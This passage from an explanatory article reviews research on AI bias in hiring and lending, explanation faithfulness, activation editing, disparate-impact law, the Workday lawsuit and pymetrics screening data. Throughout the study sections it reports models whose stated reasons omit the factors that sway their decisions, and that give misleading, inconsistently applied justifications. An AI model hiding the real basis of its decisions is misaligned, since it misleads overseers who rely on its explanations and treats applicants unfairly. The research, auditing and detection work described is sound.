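As a check, the researchers told a Gemma model to apply a preference without mentioning it in its reasoning. The procedure found 34 of 40 such preferences and identified the direction correctly each time. It also correctly excluded all 40 preferences that the model was told to state openly.

### What the search found in hiring

The hiring test used 1,336 résumés, one software engineering job and seven models released in 2025. The table gives the unverbalized advantages in percentage points. A range means several versions of the factor passed the test, such as one that changed pronouns and another that changed first names.

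| Model | Advantage for women | Advantage for Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | none reported | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | none reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | none reported |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none reported | 2.7 to 3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1 to 3.7 | 3.5 to 5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8 to 5.1 | 3.0 to 3.7 |

If a model often cites a factor, the procedure drops that factor before fully testing its effect. The table therefore leaves out any preference that a model states openly, so "none reported" doesn't mean that the model ignores the factor.

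Across hiring, loans and university admissions, every unverbalized gender effect favored women and every unverbalized racial or ethnic effect favored minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but they could not test this because they had no versions of the models from before that training.

About a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though all of them passed the corrected test. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method for independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide.

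### One debt ratio, two readings

In the study's best-known example, from the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model did not cite religion in either reply. It rejected one application, treating his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, writing that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

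Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when they were assigned a minority religion than when the same applicants were assigned a majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. The reported p-value implies roughly 350 such cases, with about 220 favoring the minority religion and 130, more than a third, going against it. This imbalance is the evidence of bias, and the two readings of the debt ratio only illustrate it.

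Another pair comes closer to a pretext case. A janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the figure inconsistent with his occupation and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. A high income for a janitor is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it applies equally to both versions. Across 1,490 such pairs, minority applicants had an advantage of 6.0 points, and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the reversals.

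### When an omission is harmless

A model may leave a legitimate factor out of its stated reasons. QwQ-32B passed candidates 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés listed Spanish, although the job description asked for no languages. A recruiter might value Spanish for dealing with customers or colleagues, but the model might also be responding to the ethnicity that Spanish suggests.

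To separate these explanations, Arcuschin and colleagues compared four languages on four other models, with 200 pairs for each combination. Spanish raised the pass rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German had little effect (−2.5 to 2.0 points). Mandarin's effect ranged from 0 to 5.5 points. They take this as a sign of an ethnic or cultural component.

The evidence is weak. None of the effects survived correction, and the four models did not include QwQ, which had shown the original effect. Spanish is also far more widely spoken in the United States than French or German, so a preference for useful languages could produce a similar pattern. A better test would vary the language and the ethnicity of the name independently.

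A factor can matter a great deal without being hidden, as tests of English proficiency show. Replacing error-filled English with flawless English raised loan approvals by 2.1 to 4.8 points on three models, whose replies rarely mentioned it. In a hiring test, it raised the pass rate by 21.5 points, but 79% of the model's replies cited it, so it didn't count as unverbalized in the study. An employer can have good reason to want clear English, but a lender would need evidence that spelling predicts repayment, and even then spelling could be a proxy for being born abroad.

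The distinction between stated and unstated factors is also imprecise. GPT-5-mini, which decided whether a reply cited a factor, matched the human consensus on 84% of a sample of 100. The study's definition counts an explicit dismissal as a citation. If a model wrote that religion was "not a factor" and then favored one religion, the filter would count religion as a stated factor. Grok often named an applicant's likely ethnicity and called it irrelevant, so the filter removed many factors that might have influenced Grok's decisions.

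### Explanations that help predict behavior

Explanations can leave something out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next one. The observer, another language model, saw the first case and the decision, and then a second case that differed in at most two features. It guessed the second decision once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

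normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Reading a model's explanations can make its decisions easier to predict. The gain is the share of prediction errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 6 / 20 = 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by another model that had reached the same decision, which is good evidence that explanations contain some information about how a model decides that an outsider could not guess.

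But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, although the principle applied equally to both cases.

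Mayne and colleagues looked for signs that models conceal social bias in particular. In an income-prediction task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two cases differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant features.

This is consistent with the hidden effects in loans and hiring. A 3.7-point shift changes the outcome, on balance, in about one case in 27, so an explanation that describes the weight of income and debt but omits religion can still help an observer predict most of the other cases.

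*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also help people predict answers to general-knowledge questions. The benefit depended on the follow-up questions and on the observer. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points when the observer was a weaker model, and by about 15 when it was a stronger one, which already guessed well without them. Justifications written after the answer helped as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it. An explanation can therefore be useful even if it doesn't record how the model reached its answer.

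### Labeling a score change by its explanation

Some audits use a model's explanations to decide whether a shift in its scores is bias. In a 2026 hiring audit by re-cinq, models scored résumés that differed in a single signal, such as a name, a country or a school, with five runs per combination. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the justifications for a pair of runs and labeled the change "justified", "bias" or "mixed". If an applicant from Lagos scored lower, for instance, the label was supposed to show whether the model had based the lower score on the location or on another concern.

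The labels were unstable. Gemini judged each combination twice, and in 1,996 combinations it was given a different pair of runs the second time. The two labels matched in 54% of these, compared with the 49% expected by chance given how often Gemini used each label. Part of the disagreement may come from real differences between the runs, since the models ran at a fairly high temperature. But a label that depends so heavily on which runs the auditor picks can't describe the combination as a whole.

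More consistent labels would still be weak evidence. Both of Claude's explanations of the debt ratio discuss only finances, so an auditor checking them for bias would probably call the difference justified. Conversely, a justification may mention Lagos because the job requires working hours that are awkward in Nigeria. re-cinq warns that a label describes only the reasoning in the sample and doesn't show that the average score changed significantly. Most of re-cinq's individual score changes were not significant.

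### Measuring how long a model reasons

An auditor can measure the length of a model's reasoning instead of reading it. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. People usually sort faster when the categories are paired according to common stereotypes, such as men with careers and women with families, than when the pairing is reversed. Lee and Lai gave models either the stereotyped pairing or the reversed one, asked them to sort a single word, such as "Steve", and counted the reasoning tokens they produced before answering.

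In a 2026 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B mostly used more tokens under the reversed rule across ten tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern or an inconsistent one for race and gender, which the researchers attribute to safety training. In *When AI Hesitates*, Lai (2026) describes the study as a way to examine what happens between the prompt and the answer.

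The finding concerns word sorting, not employment decisions. The ten tests also included flowers and insects, where extra tokens can only reflect an unusual pairing. Under the reversed gender rule, a model might likewise write more because the instruction is odd, or because it discusses whether the request is offensive. Biswas (2025), in *Position*, objects more generally to treating such intermediate text as evidence of how a model thinks.

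The human test is disputed. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption*, reports an analysis of about 109,000 sessions suggesting that people's scores depend more on a conscious effort to avoid mistakes than on automatic associations.

Evidence is mixed on whether a model's associations carry over to its decisions. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks across ten models. In the study of Chilean surnames, models strongly associated certain names with elite universities but gave those names no clear advantage in decisions. A strong association is a reason to run a matched-pair test on the decision itself.

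### Realistic prompts and hidden directions

Researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Karvonen and Marks did this after finding that a standard remedy for bias was unreliable.

Earlier studies had reported that an instruction not to discriminate removes most bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with simple prompts, using real résumés from IT workers and four different instructions. They then added realistic details, including a company's name, its locations and text about its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

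The gaps depended on the prompt in ways that would have been hard to predict. When the prompt included details about Meta and asked for one-word answers, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favored Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for a short explanation first removed the gap, and asking the models to be more selective brought it back. Meta's text praised diversity, but deleting those passages made little difference.

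Part of the increase may come from the models becoming stricter. Mistral Small 24B passed about 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one, while its racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. In log-odds, the gap rose from roughly 0.18 to 0.46, so the bias grew by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the 5.5 measured in percentage points.

The researchers then edited the activations of four models with downloadable weights:

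1. They ran the model on short invented scenarios that signaled a white or a Black person, and averaged the activations for each group at every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *u* along which the two groups differ.
3. They found the midpoint *b* between the two groups' average positions along *u*.
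4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation *v* to that midpoint:

edited *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) × *u*

The term *v* · *u* is the activation's position along the direction. If the group averages are at 1 and 5, the midpoint is 3, and an activation at 5 moves to 3 without changing in any other direction. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most tests and less than 2.5 in all of them. The directions came from invented scenarios about many kinds of decisions but also worked on real résumés, which suggests that they generalize. Most of the models lost little overall ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points for three of them and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

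### What an edit can show

Many studies use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute such as race from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it in its decisions. Researchers can test this by removing the information from the activations while leaving the résumé unchanged. If a racial gap in the model's decisions then disappears, the gap depended on something they removed.

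The removed direction may represent more than race. It is the difference between two averages, so it contains anything that differed on average between the two sets of texts. If the Black-coded names also suggested a poorer background or a different region, the direction would include class and geography too, and removing it would erase a class effect along with a racial one.

To address this, Karvonen and Marks tested a different group signal. They left out names and instead listed membership in an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favored candidates from the Black colleges, and the same edit greatly reduced the gap. The researchers acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region, but regard the edit's success as their best evidence that race was responsible. That success makes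 an explanation based only on the colleges' prestige less likely, but it can't rule out an association that the names and colleges share, such as class. To test for that, an auditor could build a second direction from names of the same race but different classes, and check whether removing it also closes the gap.

With realistic prompts, the edit also had the side effect of raising the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B passed from 53.5% to 67.0% and lowering Mistral's share from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if the groups are equally large, closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level moves the average by only 6 points. Gemma's average moved by 13.5 points, so the edit must have changed something else about how it judged candidates.

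### Moving a judge's scores both ways

Removing a direction from a model's activations shows whether a bias depends on it, and adding it to a neutral case tests whether it is enough to produce the bias. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) did both with models that score answers from 1 to 10. They attached irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and located the directions in which the activations shifted when the score fell.

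Adding such a direction to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to the original. Random directions of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model in general doesn't explain the result. Directions for other cues had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the biases partly overlap inside the model.

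Xu and colleagues claim only that these directions are sufficient to control the scores. A model may normally produce the same biased score through another mechanism, which the experiment doesn't identify.

Only one of the seven cues concerned the writer's identity, and its negative version used labels such as "extremist". It lowered scores on Llama-3.1-8B by 0.94 points on average, and by about 2 points on questions about social stereotypes. "Extremist" does not identify a social group in the way that race or sex does, and a judge might treat the label as a warning about reliability.

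The directions also helped predict which scores would fall. Given one answer whose score dropped and one whose score didn't, a simple formula based on the activations ranked the pair correctly 82% of the time on three unfamiliar sets of questions. A language model that read only the text was right about 63% of the time. An auditor could use such a formula to choose which judgments to recheck, but would have to fit new directions to look for bias by race or sex.

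## Consistent rules that still disadvantage people

A stable rule that doesn't mention any group can still leave one group with fewer jobs, as the employment-gap rule did in the warehouse example. US employment law has treated this as a possible wrong, called disparate impact, since the *Griggs* case of 1971. A claimant doesn't have to show that the employer intended harm or that the rule depends on group membership.

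### Adverse impact and business necessity

A disparate-impact case usually starts from evidence of adverse impact. Under the four-fifths rule, that means a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's. Because a low ratio can arise by chance, auditors also run a significance test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most successful group, s₂ is the rate of the other group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and p is their combined selection rate. A z of 1.96 or more is significant at the 0.05 level.

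The two checks catch different problems. If an employer picks 8 of 10 applicants from one group and 6 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.75, which violates the rule, but z is 0.98, so chance could easily explain the gap. A significant gap can also be too small to violate the rule, as it was for GPT-3.5-turbo in the name-swap audit. The rule can also miss large differences in failure rates when an employer passes nearly everyone. Pass rates of 98% and 80% have a ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the rule, although members of the second group are ten times as likely to fail.

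An employer can defend a rule that has adverse impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt another procedure that would serve the same need with less impact. For example, an employer that rejects applicants with employment gaps would need evidence that such applicants do worse in the job, and a claimant might propose a skills test instead. A principled idiosyncrasy only has to be relevant to the task, so it can fail this stricter legal test.

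### The federal retreat

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this part of the law. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The next month, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, said the agency would no longer pursue cases against neutral practices with unequal outcomes, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

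On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion challenging the theory itself. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the opinion questions whether the EEOC's long-standing reading of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, is constitutional. According to Employment Law Worldview, the opinion also favors a broader business-necessity defense and would require claimants to name a workable alternative to bring a case. The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts.

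The EEOC also plans to withdraw its 1978 guidelines on employee selection, the source of the four-fifths rule. In its agenda, the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, though National Law Review noted that the agency had not yet issued one. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring larger employers to report the makeup of their workforce by race and sex.

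These steps don't repeal disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Applicants can still sue, and the most closely watched AI hiring case is a private lawsuit.

### The Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its screening tools and been rejected every time. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she reasoned that the number of rejections, some arriving outside business hours and within an hour of applying, made it plausible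 that software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications, "such as a protected trait".

That inference was enough to let the case continue, but it would be weak as proof. If 100 employers had judged Mobley independently, their agreement would be good evidence that something in his applications counted against him, but if they all used the same rule, the 100 rejections would be closer to one rejection repeated. In either case, the rejections would not show that the decisions tracked his race, age or disability.

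In 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim together. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. Lin rejected the argument on March 6, 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), she was persuaded by the EEOC's long-standing view that the law covers applicants. The ruling relies partly on the position of an agency that no longer pursues such cases. An employer facing an age claim also has an easier defense than business necessity, because it only needs to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

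Reports of the March ruling often overstated it. Bussing (2026) explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a judge deciding a motion to dismiss asks whether there would be a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. Lin made no finding that Workday's tools disadvantage older people. Workday denies the allegations. It also says it doesn't train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability, but that doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim even if it is true.

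Later rulings have let the case continue without deciding it. On June 22, Lin allowed a claim that the tools use proxies to screen out people with health conditions. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) says the alleged proxies include medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. The complaint also lists interruptions in employment, so a rule against employment gaps could become evidence of disability discrimination. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that a judge refused Workday an immediate appeal in July. It also reports an earlier decision that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the applicants can't see the results of the company's audits.

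### Four million applications screened by games

The best public evidence on a hiring algorithm in use concerns another vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to tell at least 50 of the employer's current staff apart from random people in its database by how they play. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommends those above 0.5. Employers usually reject the rest without anyone looking at their applications.

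Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. They first pooled all the recommendations, as researchers at pymetrics had done in a 2023 paper, then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. The correction in the last column limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

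| Applicants | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

In the pooled figures, the ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths. But 82 positions had adverse impact against them, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives this as the share of Black applicants, which was actually 31%.)

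Pooling results can cancel out gaps in opposite directions, as it did across occupations in the Bocconi study. It can also mislead if one group applies more often to jobs that accept most people, as in Simpson's paradox. In the pymetrics data, including the other positions also made the gaps look smaller. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that 11,513 more applications from Black people would have succeeded if the models in the 82 positions had recommended them as often as the most successful group. The gap averages 29 percentage points within those positions, but 7.5 points across all applications from Black people.

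Title VII guidelines call for measuring adverse impact job by job, so the separate analysis is more relevant. It compares each group with whichever group did best, which makes gaps somewhat easier to find. But the same method flagged only four positions for white applicants, so that added sensitivity can't explain the 82. New York City's official guidance on hiring audits appears to let vendors pool data from many employers, so an audit that follows it could miss the same kind of gap.

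About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected positions and people. The measured gaps could also be too large or too small if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

### What the selection rates leave open

Selection rates can't show why the gaps arose. The models received only records of how people played, without names or stated races, and pymetrics tries to remove adverse impact from each model before using it. Group membership could still affect the scores indirectly. If an employer's current staff came mostly from one group, and that group tended to play differently for reasons unrelated to the work, the model would learn to score that group's style of play higher. The gaps could also arise because the games measure an ability that the job needs and that differed, on average, between the groups of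 applicants.

Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about whether the games predict performance, which Bommasani and colleagues did not have. The training method doesn't provide it either, because a model trained to tell current staff from random people learns to identify people who resemble the staff, and they may not be the people who would do the job well. An employer could collect better evidence by hiring some applicants regardless of their scores and later comparing scores with performance in each group. Without such evidence, researchers can identify adverse impact but can't determine whether the rule was justified.

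### Rejected by every employer

In the same data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendations, an outcome Bommasani and colleagues call systemic rejection. If each model rejected a random 41.8% of applicants, the average rate in the data, the chance of ten rejections would be 0.418¹⁰, or about 1 in 6,000.

Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people. The figures for four applications are more reliable because they cover 35,712 people. Of these, 10% received no recommendations, compared with about 3% expected from the same simple calculation. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's rejection rate, and systemic rejection was more common than this baseline predicted for every number of applications.

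The paper attributes the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. One mechanism is that pymetrics stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so if someone plays badly on one distracted afternoon, that result counts in all of those applications. Noise in a single test then looks like a stable judgment of the person. Employers also shared 42 of the models, although few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

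But employers who used different vendors would also agree to some extent if some applicants really were weaker. Suppose a tenth of applicants each have a 90% chance of failing any given screening. Each of them would have a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of failing ten in a row, so about 3.5% of all applicants would fail all ten even if the employers had nothing in common.

Bommasani and colleagues used the 2022 field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters as a comparison. In that experiment, repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if employers decided independently. But it can't rule out differences in ability, because its designers made the invented résumés equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree on whom to reject. A better comparison would be to send the same real applications to several vendors and measure whether models from the same vendor agree more than models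 from different vendors.

### Arbitrary rules at scale

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They call this rule arbitrary because it doesn't serve the employer's own aims, but they argue that it usually doesn't wrong the people it excludes, since applicants have no general right to a rational decision. If the employer has a further duty, such as to act in the public interest, they argue that the wrong lies in breaking that duty. They make exceptions for settings such as criminal justice, where people have other rights that make arbitrary treatment wrong.

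When a thousand managers each have their own quirks, a person rejected by one for wearing plain shoelaces can try the next employer. If one algorithm replaces all those managers, every employer applies the same rule, and that person may be shut out of a whole sector. Creel and Hellman hold that a harm this serious needs a justification. Identifying good workers would count toward one, but an arbitrary rule doesn't do that.

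Creel and Hellman add that an algorithm could satisfy the usual statistical measures of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals everywhere it is used. A name-swap test wouldn't reveal this either, because the excluded people may have no recognized group in common. They therefore propose making decisions less uniform, for example by adding some randomness, instead of trying to remove every arbitrary criterion.

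### Counting jobs instead of rejections

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that a shared algorithm doesn't by itself leave more people without work. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and both rank them A, B, C. The first firm hires A, so the second hires B, and only C is left out. If the firms used different rankings, one person would still be left out. Using several algorithms would get more people hired only if it also created more jobs.

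Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about groups. One biased algorithm could put an entire group at the bottom of every firm's list, which is less likely to happen with many independent algorithms. But even with many algorithms, a person can miss out on every job without coming last on any list, for instance if every firm ranks them second and hires someone else. Which system is more likely to exclude a whole group depends on how the algorithms behave. They accept that many different algorithms can use more information than one, although an employer might get the same benefit by combining them into a single system.

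The pymetrics data fit their model poorly at the screening stage. The pymetrics models recommend rejecting everyone who scores below 0.5, however many others have already found work, rather than choosing the best remaining candidate. A person who fails one model will therefore also fail at any other employer that uses it with the same game results. This supports Creel and Hellman's worry about repeated rejection. But the data don't record who was hired, so they don't contradict the claim that the number of people without jobs stays the same.

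Pymetrics, a single vendor, applied different rules for different jobs. Bommasani and colleagues had it run 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs. When the researchers sampled from jobs that each person might plausibly have sought, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. Applicants could therefore avoid complete exclusion, but some would have had to apply for many more jobs.

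Hedden and Raghavan's count also leaves out whether the same people lose each time. Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year. If one fixed ranking decides, the same ten people could be out of work for five years in a row. If the result were random each year, a given person's chance of losing five times in a row would be 1 in 100,000. Ten people are unemployed each year either way, but long unemployment can damage a person's health, savings and later job prospects. Spreading the losses makes hiring less accurate if the ranking identifies good workers, but does almost no harm if the ranking is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore strongest when applied to rules that nobody has shown to predict performance, and pymetrics' rules may or may not be among them.

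Hedden and Raghavan show that, for groups, the risk is equal if the algorithms rank people at random. The pymetrics models didn't rank people at random, since they had adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 positions and against white applicants in 4. But without similar data from other vendors, we can't tell whether a more varied market would have treated Black applicants better.

Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm. The study partly supports this, because a single vendor held comparable records for 156 employers and could rerun its models on the same people. But this advantage depends on access. The researchers had an agreement that gave pymetrics no veto over their findings, while the applicants suing Workday must build their case without its own bias tests.
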